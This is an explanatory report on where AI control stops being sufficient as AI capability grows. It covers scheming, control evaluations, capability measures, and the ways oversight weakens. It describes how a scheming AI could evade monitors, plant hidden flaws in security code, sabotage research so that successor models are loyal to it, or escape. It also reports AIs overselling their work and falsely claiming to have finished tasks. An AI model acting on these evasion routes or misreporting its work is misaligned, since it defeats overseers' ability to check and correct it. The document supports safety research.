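# Estimates of the capability level at which AI control stops being sufficient

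## What is AI control, and what counts as sufficient?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to prevent catastrophe even if an advanced AI system has goals its developers never intended and works against the safety measures around it. People and other AIs review what the system does, the developer limits what it can access, and ordinary computer security supports these measures. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research argued for this approach in 2024 in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*.

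Proponents of AI control do not expect it to work forever. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote from the start that it would fail for arbitrarily powerful AIs. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) calls control a necessary second line of defence for models at or moderately above human level, but expects it to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent ones. This report covers estimates of where, in the wide range between those levels, control stops being sufficient. People usually state these estimates as a multiple of research speed or by comparison with top human experts, and the estimates differ widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts do not even agree on what combination or level of capabilities an AI would need before humans could lose control of it.

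### Alignment and control

An AI is aligned if its aims are the intended ones, and misaligned otherwise. Misalignment can be mundane. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the work, but an AI can behave this way without plotting anything.

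Control is meant to deal with scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its misaligned aims and works to gain power later. A scheming AI behaves well while it is being watched, because good behaviour gets it into a position to do something else, so a developer learns little from seeing only good behaviour. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that no machine-learning technique known in 2024 could settle whether a capable model was scheming, though they allowed that some future breakthrough might.

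In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Shlegeris told Daniel Filan that there are two reasons you might be safe from an AI that could cause trouble on purpose. It might not try, or it might try as hard as it can and be unable to. Alignment aims for the first and control for the second, so a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI schemes, and a one in ten chance that a schemer would get past the control measures, the overall risk is one in a hundred.

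The main reason to separate control from alignment, though a developer would like both, is that control is easier to check. Control depends on what an AI can do, whereas alignment depends on what it wants. Filan compared checking control to asking whether somebody can break through a wall, and checking alignment to asking how a neural network encodes desires. Companies that are serious about security already can't be sure that no employee is working for an attacker, so they build systems that would stay secure even if one were. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want AI companies to treat their AIs with the same suspicion.

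AI control depends on somebody continuing to watch the AI, whereas an aligned AI would remain safe even if its overseers were careless for a week. This is why Greenblatt and Shlegeris object to calling a system "aligned" when people mean that it is safe and useful under supervision.

AI control sounds similar to an older proposal, "boxing", which would lock an AI up so that it can hardly affect anything. Greenblatt told Filan that one could rename control to boxing "in some sense", but that the word suggests an enormously powerful system under extreme restriction. Redwood Research pictures control as dealing with AIs much closer to human ability. These AIs get fairly broad freedom to act, because they need it to do a lot of work, while people and weaker AIs check on them.

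Those weaker AIs are called "trusted" because their developers judge them too weak to be scheming. Shlegeris's example in 2024 was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whose ideas about how it might seize power were not very good. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, since a trusted AI can still make mistakes and a smarter one can fool it. An untrusted AI is any AI that might be scheming, and control measures are designed as if it were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists using humans and relatively trusted, weaker systems together to monitor untrusted, smarter systems as one of the frontiers of the field.

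Developers run a control evaluation to test whether the AI could cause a catastrophe despite the control measures. A human team plays the hostile AI and looks for the best plan it could follow, and the evaluators estimate how likely this particular AI would be to carry out such a plan successfully. The evaluation doesn't depend on whether the AI is actually scheming.

### Three properties on one line

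The argument for control as a strategy rests on three properties that an AI may have, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris define as follows.

- An AI is *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably final) in the absence of countermeasures.
- It is *transformatively useful* if, fully deployed, it could substantially reduce the risk from the AIs that come after it. It would probably do so by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, for which they suggested perhaps 30.
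- It is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading control measures, or at sabotaging control evaluations, that controlling it is infeasible.

"Uncontrollable" is a technical term here. An uncontrollable AI might still be safe because it is aligned, but control can no longer be the reason it is safe.

Now put the points where these properties first appear on a line that runs from weaker to stronger AI. Two orders matter:

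```
         weaker AI  ------------------------------------>  stronger AI

Order A  ------ dangerous --- useful ============ uncontrollable ------

Order B  ------ dangerous --- uncontrollable ------------ useful ------
```

Order A includes a stretch, drawn with a double line, where AIs can do work that changes the situation and developers can still control them. A company could stay there for as long as circumstances allow and use the AIs to work on alignment, find security holes, or develop ways for governments to enforce agreements about AI. With luck, this work will produce a replacement for control before the company builds an AI that control can't handle.

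Order B has no stretch in which AIs are both useful and controllable. Control would still protect people from the AIs between "dangerous" and "uncontrollable", but every AI that the company could safely use would be too weak to help much with the next one. The company would reach uncontrollable AI having made little progress on the alignment problem. So the case for control as a plan, rather than as a temporary precaution, requires "uncontrollable" to come after "useful", with enough of a gap to do the alignment work.

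If AIs became useful long before they reached the point marked "dangerous", nobody would need control in between. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt this will happen. An AI that could greatly speed up safety research would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans and write software, and a good understanding of its own situation. An AI that wanted to survive on its own and accumulate power would need about the same things. They therefore expect the first transformatively useful AIs to be very dangerous without countermeasures. They also expect order A, but this is a prediction about AI capabilities and doesn't follow from the definitions.

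### Catching the AI first

AI control succeeds if a scheming AI causes no catastrophe before its developers catch it. Control can therefore succeed even if the AI schemes throughout its deployment, as long as the scheming never leads to catastrophe. Control evaluations also count a serious attempt as a success for control if someone catches it in time.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* defines catching an AI as seeing it do things that are strong, direct evidence of scheming. One piece of bad code is weak evidence, since honest programmers write plenty of it. The evidence is much stronger if several copies of an AI cooperate to plant a flaw in the company's security software, hide it from the reviewers and then exploit it. Such a catch matters because the developer may well stop using the model, and governments have something concrete to act on. If the company keeps using the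 model, it can at least study the attempt, see which measures worked, and use what it learns to build better ones.

A familiar worry about powerful AI is that humans have to get their defences right on the first critical try, because a single failure may be irreversible. A scheming AI is also on its first try, and if humans see its attempt fail, it may never get another chance.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without escaping. Greenblatt raised with Filan the possibility that an AI doing alignment research for a company could produce research that makes the next AI loyal to the current AI instead of to humanity. Measures against escape wouldn't detect this, so for control to be sufficient, the developer also has to judge the quality of the research.

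The standard also depends heavily on how people respond after catching the AI. A company with rivals close behind might keep the model running despite the evidence. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly deploy a schemer, including the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value. After such a company catches the AI, its control measures still have to stop later attempts. Most techniques for preventing further attempts require humans to understand something of what the AI did, so they too would fail against a vastly superhuman AI.

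### Sufficient for what?

Whether control is sufficient depends on how capable the AI is, but also on what measures the developer applies, what work it demands of the AI, and how much risk it accepts. The same AI can therefore be controllable in one situation and not in another, and a change in any one of the four factors can be enough to make the difference.

Whether control is sufficient depends partly on the work the AI does, which is the easiest factor to overlook. Imagine a single AI inside an AI company, roughly as capable as a good human expert, whose first job is to write code. A trusted model checks every change before it runs, humans read the changes that look suspicious, and automated tests run on the rest. To do harm, the AI has to get bad code past all of these checks, and each failed attempt risks exposing it. If a careful control evaluation finds that it would almost never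 succeed, the AI is controllable for this job.

Then the company's leaders ask the same AI whether they should spend their remaining lead over competitors on alignment research or on pushing for an international agreement, and they intend to follow its answer without working through the question themselves. No test exists for whether the answer is right. Thoughtful experts disagree about such questions, so a subtly harmful recommendation would look much like an honest one, and by the time the results were in, it might be too late to change course. The AI could do harm without evading anyone, so it is uncontrollable for this job, even though it is no smarter than it was when it was writing code and the same measures are in place.

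Greenblatt made this point more generally in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). A developer can decide task by task whether to trust the AI outright or keep control. But approaches that rely mostly on control don't seem to work for crucial tasks that are extremely hard to check. Greenblatt's example is working out the overall strategy for handling AI risk.

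The leaders could have their best people spend a month looking for flaws in the AI's reasoning, and act only on what survives. That might bring the task back within reach of control, but using the advice would then require a month of those people's time.

The limit of control depends on how much risk is accepted. As AIs become more capable, the chance that a schemer would get past the control measures presumably rises gradually, and the limit is wherever somebody decides that the chance is too high. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say in a footnote that in practice they care about the exact probability of safety, not a binary threshold. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it is past the limit. A company with no serious rivals can stop early, while one that expects a more reckless competitor to overtake it within months may reasonably go further,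 since stopping has its own risks.

### Two ways to fail

The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan for how a responsible AI company should handle the arrival of very powerful AI, defines Max-C as the highest capability at which control remains effective. Under this definition, control stops being effective when its measures no longer prevent catastrophe, or when they prevent it only by making the AI useless.

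Control measures might still be able to prevent a catastrophe when people can no longer tell whether they would. This could happen if the human team can no longer think of plans as good as the AI's, or if the AI can hide its abilities from the people who measure them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat this as a separate limit. For a company deciding whether to deploy, it is much the same as the measures failing, because a safeguard the company can't evaluate is a poor reason to go ahead.

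Control can also fail by restricting an AI so much that it does too little useful work. This kind of failure gets less attention, but without it the idea of a limit would hardly make sense, because a developer can always make an AI safer by letting it do less, or by switching it off. For example, humans could read and understand every line of code a very fast AI writes before any of it runs, but the AI would then work only as fast as they could read. Any claim that control works up to some capability level has to mean that it works there while the AI still gets a worthwhile amount done.

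There are few firm figures for how much of a company's resources control would take. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed in 2024 that it would take maybe 10% once AI assistance had doubled the speed at which an AI company works, but they warned that good estimates were hard to give before anyone had seriously tried to do it efficiently. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* also expects that containing and overseeing AI will require increasingly costly measures as capability grows. A company under pressure can drop the checks that slow it down most, which restores the useful work it was losing but increases the risk of catastrophe, even though its AI is no more capable than before.

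## How is the capability level measured?

AI capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where each additional degree is the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark score can usually show that one model is better than another, but one more point might mean a tiny improvement or a huge one. People who estimate the limit of control therefore describe capability in more concrete terms, by how much an AI would speed up research or how it would compare with human experts.

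Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, published by the end of 2024, combines both questions in one scheme. Much of the later discussion uses its terms.

### Labour acceleration

An AI accelerates AI R&D (research and development) labour by a factor of Y if it is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AIs, as having all its employees work Y times faster. For example, a company has a "3x AI" if its leaders would be equally happy to keep it or to go back to the AIs that were public in January 2023 and have all their staff think, type and hold meetings three times as fast. The company has the same number of chips for experiments either way.

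The definition assumes that the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries, so a very capable AI gets less credit if each question costs a lot to answer. It also assumes that the company has had a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the AI into its work. It excludes hardware research, which Greenblatt admits is a simplification.

Greenblatt chose this unit because he worries about AIs that could greatly accelerate R&D, especially AI R&D, where progress soon produces even more capable AIs. The overall speed of AI progress would be a less direct measure of an AI's capability, because it also depends on how much a shortage of computing power ("compute") slows research and how much progress comes from better hardware. People disagree about both, and neither is a property of the AI. For example, a company that lost half its chips would do research more slowly, even though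 its AI would be just as capable.

Greenblatt liked the other options for measuring capability less. One was how smart an AI seems, but people disagree radically about that. Another was Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards a model needs, but Anthropic hadn't defined any above ASL-3 when he wrote.

### The ladder

Greenblatt names four levels. The table gives his guesses about each, and he put question marks after the first two task lengths.

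| Level | Feels roughly as smart as | Speed of AI progress as a whole | Length of task it can do | Anthropic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | a fairly junior engineer | 1.6x | 4 hours | late ASL-3 or early ASL-4 |
| 10x AI | a median engineer at a top AI company | 3.2x | 2 days | late ASL-4 or early ASL-5 |
| TEDAI | a top human expert | very unclear, perhaps 15x | over a year | ASL-5 or higher |
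| Very generally superhuman AI | no human comparison | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

The junior engineer in the first row is from the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. A 3x AI knows far more than this person, works very fast, doesn't give up, and is better at acting on its own and sorting out software problems. It also does some really stupid things. Part of the speed-up comes from close collaboration with humans, and part from longer tasks that the AI does alone, asking for help when needed. A 10x AI keeps these advantages and is about as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, though still somewhat less robust than a person.

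Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) is the capability level at which human help stops mattering. Such an AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that can be done remotely, works at least twice as fast, and has a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The experts may use only AIs from January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could pass the question to the AI being tested, and the test would compare the AI with itself.

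Taken literally, this is a very demanding standard. Some engineer in the chip supply chain will know things about one operation that no AI has had the chance to learn, so AIs might fall short of TEDAI long after they had surpassed people at everything important. When a reader raised this, Greenblatt replied that he now means an AI you would rather hire than any human expert, leaving aside experience specific to one narrow job. Even this standard may be higher than it sounds, because AI abilities are uneven. An AI that beats the best humans at the tasks it is worst at will probably be far better than them at many others.

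Very generally superhuman AIs greatly outperform humans at virtually everything. Greenblatt says little more about them because he thinks hardly anything can be said.

### From labour to overall progress

A 10x AI speeds up AI progress by less than ten times, because some progress comes from training on more chips, and researchers have to wait for their experiments however fast they think. Greenblatt gives a rough conversion that accounts for both.

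Let L be the labour acceleration and s the share of AI progress that comes from software, meaning better algorithms and methods as opposed to more compute. Faster labour adds L − 1 to the speed of software research, but a shortage of compute takes away a fraction t of that gain. Software research then runs at (L − 1)(1 − t) + 1 times its old speed, while the rest of progress carries on as before:

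```
total speed-up  =  s[(L − 1)(1 − t) + 1] + (1 − s)
```

Greenblatt sets s, software's share of total progress, at 2/5 and, for a 3x AI, sets t, the share of the gain lost to limited compute, at about 25%. Software research then runs 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 times as fast, and total progress is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast. Total progress would be 1.8 times as fast with no compute bottleneck and 1.4 times as fast if the bottleneck removed half the gain, so the guess about compute doesn't matter much at this level.

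The compute bottleneck matters more for a 10x AI. The total speedup is 4.6x with no bottleneck and 2.8x if half the gain is lost to compute. Greenblatt's central figure is 3.2x. He doesn't state the share of the gain lost to compute, t, but solving 3.2 = 1 + 0.4 × 9 × (1 − t) gives about 39%. This is higher than the 25% he used for a 3x AI, and he explained the difference by comparing it to tax brackets. Compute holds labour back more as labour gets faster, so the fourth doubling of labour speed loses more than the first.

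Control's proponents have used 30x as a figure for the AIs they hope to get work from. At that level, the estimate of total progress depends mostly on the guess about compute. With no bottleneck, total progress is 0.4 × 29 + 1 = 12.6 times as fast. Greenblatt also suggests taking the square root of the labour figure as a rule of thumb. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so total progress is only 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 = 2.8 times as fast. A 10x AI gives the same 2.8x when a compute bottleneck removes half the gain, so somebody who saw only the overall pace of progress couldn't tell the two AIs apart.

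In April 2026 Greenblatt used a different conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He now put software's share of progress at about 2/3, and took the speed of software research to be

```
labour^0.55 × compute^0.45
```

where both quantities are multiples of their old values. If compute stays fixed, 4x labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15x, for software research and about 1.75x for AI progress as a whole. The next table puts the old and new conversions side by side. Greenblatt did not work out the 30x row himself, and 30x is at the edge of the range for which he trusts the newer formula.

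| Labour acceleration | No bottleneck (s = 2/5) | Half the gain lost (s = 2/5) | Square root (s = 2/5) | 2026 formula (s = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 2.8x | 1.9x | 2.7x |
| 30x | 12.6x | 6.8x | 2.8x | 4.7x |

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents either. He finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and these would turn the 4.7x in the last row into 2.2x or 7.5x.

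Other forecasters get different answers from the same kind of reasoning. On Greenblatt's 2026 numbers, AI progress doubles in speed when labour acceleration reaches about 5.3x. He estimates that the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8x. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those it was seeing. It had reported gains of about 4x, so this would mean 40x. Greenblatt suspects, though, that Anthropic may mean something different by productivity.

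### How much does compute hold research back?

These differences come mostly from disagreement over whether more and faster thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, extra labour soon stops helping because the chips remain the limit.

The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in Greenblatt's 2026 formula, and lower values mean replacement is harder. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate for AI research, but Epoch pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, and compute kept the weight of 0.45 that Greenblatt gives it, 30x labour would make software research less than 4 times as fast, compared with 6.5 times in his formula. Even unlimited labour couldn't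 make it much more than 7 times as fast.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's companies, but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress on algorithms should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more, unless today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops helping.

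In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more extreme case, in which each employee of their company had 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a human. This would multiply the available labour by 900. The five thought that AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. The sample was small, and the interviewers already knew all five people. But nobody has observed a company with this much labour, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that the mathematical models may not hold for extremely large amounts of it.

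### Where the unit breaks down

Labour acceleration compares help from an AI with faster work by humans. This comparison is awkward when AIs do things that humans never did. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gave the example of reasoning models, which companies train with a lot of help from other AIs that generate data and judge answers. A company whose staff ran at double speed but couldn't use AIs in this way might not have made equally good models, since the method might not work without that help. In that case, a model like GPT-4.1 may already have accelerated AI R&D labour by more than 2x, which is clearly not what the term was meant to convey.

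Greenblatt replied that he only counts work that employees might do or would typically do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. He offered a narrower one that covers only research engineering, which companies could test by comparing engineers with and without AI. The commenter then raised the opposite problem, that an AI might be unimpressive at typical engineering but so good at mass-producing environments for training other AIs that it sets off runaway progress. Somebody who had estimated that control works "up to 10x" would not anticipate this AI. A reply in the same thread suggested using two tests and taking whichever the AI passes first: 2x on work that humans would otherwise do, or AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast for any reason.

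A reader of Redwood Research's post on Mythos, an Anthropic model, made a similar complaint. The reader argued that even very fast programmers who write everything by hand would write less code than ordinary programmers with AI, because writing code would still take them a lot of effort, and they would spend the time on something else. A company of fast programmers and one using AI might be equally productive overall but do different work.

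The unit also stops being very useful once AIs make human researchers obsolete. Greenblatt thinks TEDAI might correspond to more than 30x, but says the figure would depend heavily on cost, speed, and how well research can be split among many copies working at once. At that point, cheaper chips could double the multiplier without making any single AI smarter. He also finds the unit less helpful for arguments about misalignment beyond that level, partly because nobody has a good idea what such systems would be like.

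He later wished he had included another level, AI that can fully automate AI R&D. This level probably comes before TEDAI. Ignoring cost, a TEDAI could do all AI research because it beats top experts at virtually everything, but an AI that can do all AI research might still be worse than people at, say, interpreting images. Its developers would have to fix every such weakness to reach TEDAI. The missing level matters for control because AI progress could speed up enormously before anyone builds a TEDAI. An estimate that control lasts "until TEDAI" may therefore include a period when humans no longer do any of the research.

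The multiplier is also hard to measure. Greenblatt thinks careful surveys of employees are among the best methods available. But when the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that no single metric is good enough, and propose tracking 14 together, including how researchers spend their time and what AIs are allowed to do without approval.

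### Task length and percentiles

A popular alternative is to ask how long a task an AI can handle. Greenblatt calls this "t-AGI", where t is the time the task would take a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures this as an AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Task length is based on how long people with relevant expertise took to do the tasks.

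A time horizon is easier to measure than labour acceleration, since it doesn't require anyone to imagine a company whose staff all work three times as fast. But Greenblatt wasn't confident that task length was the key variable, and he had no good sense of what the various lengths were like. A commenter added that success depends on how much compute the AI may use for the attempt. Labour acceleration deals with this by fixing the budget.

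Events since then have made it harder to convert between the two. In spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He thought the horizon was about 20 times shorter on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter still on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The horizon also drops sharply if an AI has to succeed 90% of the time instead of half the time. The same AI can thus have a horizon of hours or of years, depending on the task and the required success rate.

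A working month divided by 20 is about eight hours, already twice the four hours that Greenblatt had matched with a 3x AI. Yet his best guess for the labour acceleration at Anthropic that April was only about 1.55x. AIs' ability to do long tasks sped up AI research less than he had expected, at least for tasks that AIs could check themselves.

Time horizons are also hard to forecast from. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one assumption about how the horizon grows could move the AI Futures Project model's date for a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The post therefore relies more on direct estimates of uplift, meaning how much AI helps researchers, even if these are rough.

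Google DeepMind compares AIs with people by percentile. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI", meaning AI that would rank at or above the 99th percentile if somebody compared it with skilled adults across "a wide range" of work that isn't physical. This is a noticeably lower standard than TEDAI. One skilled adult in a hundred is at or above the 99th percentile, which in a large profession means thousands of people, whereas TEDAI has to beat the very best. Exceptional AGI can also have more weaknesses, because it has to do well on "a wide range" of tasks rather than "virtually all" of them, and its definition has no requirement on speed or cost. Shah and colleagues use the level to say which AIs their plan covers, not to estimate where control fails, and they leave new risks from superintelligence for later work.

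### Thirty times what?

In arguments about control, "30x" can refer to at least three things: labour, the overall pace of R&D, or safety research alone. As the conversions above show, a 30x acceleration of labour might speed up R&D overall by less than 3x. Under Greenblatt's original formula, a 30x acceleration of AI progress as a whole would require a labour acceleration of at least 73.5x, even with no compute bottleneck.

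"Labour" is also ambiguous, because it can be accelerated in series or in parallel. Greenblatt normally means serial acceleration, where the same people work faster. Parallel acceleration, where the company has more people of the same kind, helps much less at the same multiple, because many research steps have to wait for the step before. The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, combines both in its definition of a "superhuman coder". Under this definition, the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder may still be less capable than a 30x AI, despite the larger numbers, because the definition covers only coding and such an AI might be unable to tell which experiments are worth running.

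People also quote how much an AI produces, and these figures tend to be larger than the labour acceleration. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR has used a simple model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on all their other work. In this model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

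The starting point varies too. Greenblatt counts from the AIs of January 2023. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts from an AI that has already automated software engineering, and assumes that research with TEDAI goes ten times as fast as research with that AI, given the same compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) places the same two milestones at 0 and 1 on an index of capability. A 10x measured from an AI that has automated software engineering is therefore a much larger claim than Greenblatt's 10x.

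The speedup in safety research matters most to the case for control, since control is supposed to buy time for that research. Greenblatt expects his numbers to carry over to other digital R&D as long as it is as measurable as AI R&D and developers optimize their AIs for it equally hard. Safety research may well meet neither condition. As Chan and colleagues point out, progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, particularly if AIs try to hide misbehaviour, so it may also be harder to accelerate. An AI that made capabilities researchers 30 times faster could make safety researchers only 5 times faster, and it would still count as a 30x AI on Greenblatt's scale.

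## Why would control weaken as AI becomes more capable?

AI control weakens mainly because the overseers don't improve as fast as the AI they oversee, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued in a 2024 piece for Redwood Research. The overseers are people, whose abilities hardly change from year to year, and trusted AIs, which have to stay weak enough that nobody suspects them of scheming. The untrusted AI can keep getting more capable. Once the gap is large enough, the overseers either miss too much bad behavior or have to restrict the AI so heavily that it stops being useful.

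General ability is one of several things that can make an AI harder to control. Others are working faster, running in more copies, planning better than the people testing it, thinking without writing its thoughts down, and producing work that people can't understand. These may grow at different rates, so two AIs that both accelerate R&D labour by 30x could differ a lot in how hard they are to control, for example if only one reasons in readable text.

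### When the overseer is weaker than the AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an AI trying to get past it, and rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system.

Only the difference between two Elo ratings matters. If the overseer has rating O and the AI has rating A, then

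```
chance that the overseer wins  =  1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))
```

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

Engels and colleagues used two kinds of rating. A model's general Elo, a rough measure of its overall ability, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Each model also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the AI being overseen. The formula applies to the game ratings, and a 400-point gap in general Elo can produce a smaller or larger gap in a particular game. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra intelligence stops helping once both players know how to force a draw.

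The four games were as follows.

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In *Debate*, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge, who is the overseer, decides which side is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a flaw in a short program and another decides whether the program looks suspicious.
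- In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides who won.

The next table gives estimated success rates for an overseer 400 general Elo points below the AI. The last column shows which side's game rating rises faster with general ability.

| Game | Overseer succeeds | Who gains more from extra ability |
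|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | overseen AI |
| Wargames | 9.4% | overseer |

Although debate looks much better than the others, its judge adds almost nothing at this gap, because a coin flip would be right half the time.

The percentages come from lines fitted to the results, and they already include some help for the overseer because Engels and colleagues assume "nested" oversight. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, and both sides' game ratings rise one for one with general Elo. An overseer 400 general Elo points behind the AI then has a 50% chance of success. With one model in between, each step covers only 200 points and succeeds 76% of the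 time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. A third step lowers this to 56%, because every step is another chance to fail. In games that favour the AI at equal ability, a single step seems to work best.

AI control can't simply use this chain. A developer trusts the weakest model because it is too weak to scheme, and that reason doesn't apply to a stronger model that has passed a check. If the stronger model is a schemer that passed anyway, it will then oversee the next model.

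The last column of the table is more encouraging, because in three of the four games the overseer gained more from extra ability than the AI did. Oversight might get easier if trusted AIs could improve in step with untrusted ones, but trusted AIs fall behind. Backdoor Code is the exception among the four games, and the closest to the work AIs do inside an AI company. But stronger models did better there because more of their flaws worked, and their working flaws were no more likely than weaker models' to get past the reviewer.

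These percentages are not estimates of how often a real company would catch a real attempt. The models were role-playing, no humans were among the overseers, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. Each game also tests one check in isolation, whereas control relies on several layers. No one has a conversion from Elo points to labour acceleration, so the results don't show whether a 10x or a 30x AI would be 400 points ahead of its overseers.

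How much a low detection rate weakens control also depends on how many harmful actions the AI needs to take. If overseers have an independent 10% chance of catching each action, an AI that needs 20 actions goes undetected about 12% of the time, while one that needs a single action goes undetected 90% of the time.

### More work than people can read

Even an AI no smarter than its overseers could overwhelm them if it worked fast enough in enough copies. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text people would have to supervise if AIs did AI research. Lermen assumes 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would produce 10 million tokens a second, or roughly a trillion a day.

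Suppose 1,000 people read this output at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. They would get through 600 million words a week, or about 100 million (10⁸) a day. The agents write about 10,000 times as much as these people can read.

Lermen expects the ratio to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3x a year. If the number of agents grows at this rate from September 2026, it will be about 120 times larger after four years, and the ratio will rise to around a million. This estimate leaves out efficiency improvements, which would let the same chips run more agents.

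Control usually relies on a trusted AI to pick out what people should review. In experiments that Greenblatt and Shlegeris described for Redwood Research, people audited the 2% of code that looked most suspicious. But 2% of Lermen's trillion tokens is about 200 times what the 1,000 readers could read. They could read only one ten-thousandth of the total, so control would depend almost entirely on how well the trusted AI chose that portion.

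OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. Automated monitors watch all internal work in which Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, uses tools, and they page people who can stop the work. Even people who are very good at judging what the monitors send them can miss a catastrophe that the monitors overlooked.

An AI monitor weaker than the model it oversees may not understand what it reads, and a strong one may itself be a schemer. Lermen points out that a reliable and aligned automated overseer is one of the goals of alignment research, so a plan to automate that research can't depend on already having one.

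An AI's speed can also weaken control. A careful review that takes a day can reliably detect bad actions but still come too late if the AI can do all the damage in an hour. Making the AI wait for approval each time would waste its speed. People also have to understand the work as well as read it, and some argue that this limits how fast overseen research can go.

People also pay less attention when things go well. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people gradually stopped double-checking systems that performed reliably, and expects the effect to be worse with AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. An AI that makes fewer honest mistakes may therefore get less scrutiny, even though a schemer would also want to make few visible mistakes.

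Lermen calculated these figures for a hypothetical company. The number of agents is plausible, since Lermen cites a report of Anthropic running thousands of alignment research agents at once. But much of the text would be routine or repetitive, and the agents' final results would be much shorter than their reasoning. The calculation shows that people would have to delegate most of the reading, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful actions would then get through.

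### When the test team can't keep up

A control evaluation is trustworthy only if the human team can find plans at least as good as the AI's. The team doesn't have to be smarter than the AI, because it has advantages that Redwood Research listed in 2024: time to think, knowledge of the safety measures, and practice. The team can spend months on a plan with help from other AIs, watch it fail, and try something else. The AI gets little such practice, and it may not know whether an apparent opportunity is real or part of a test.

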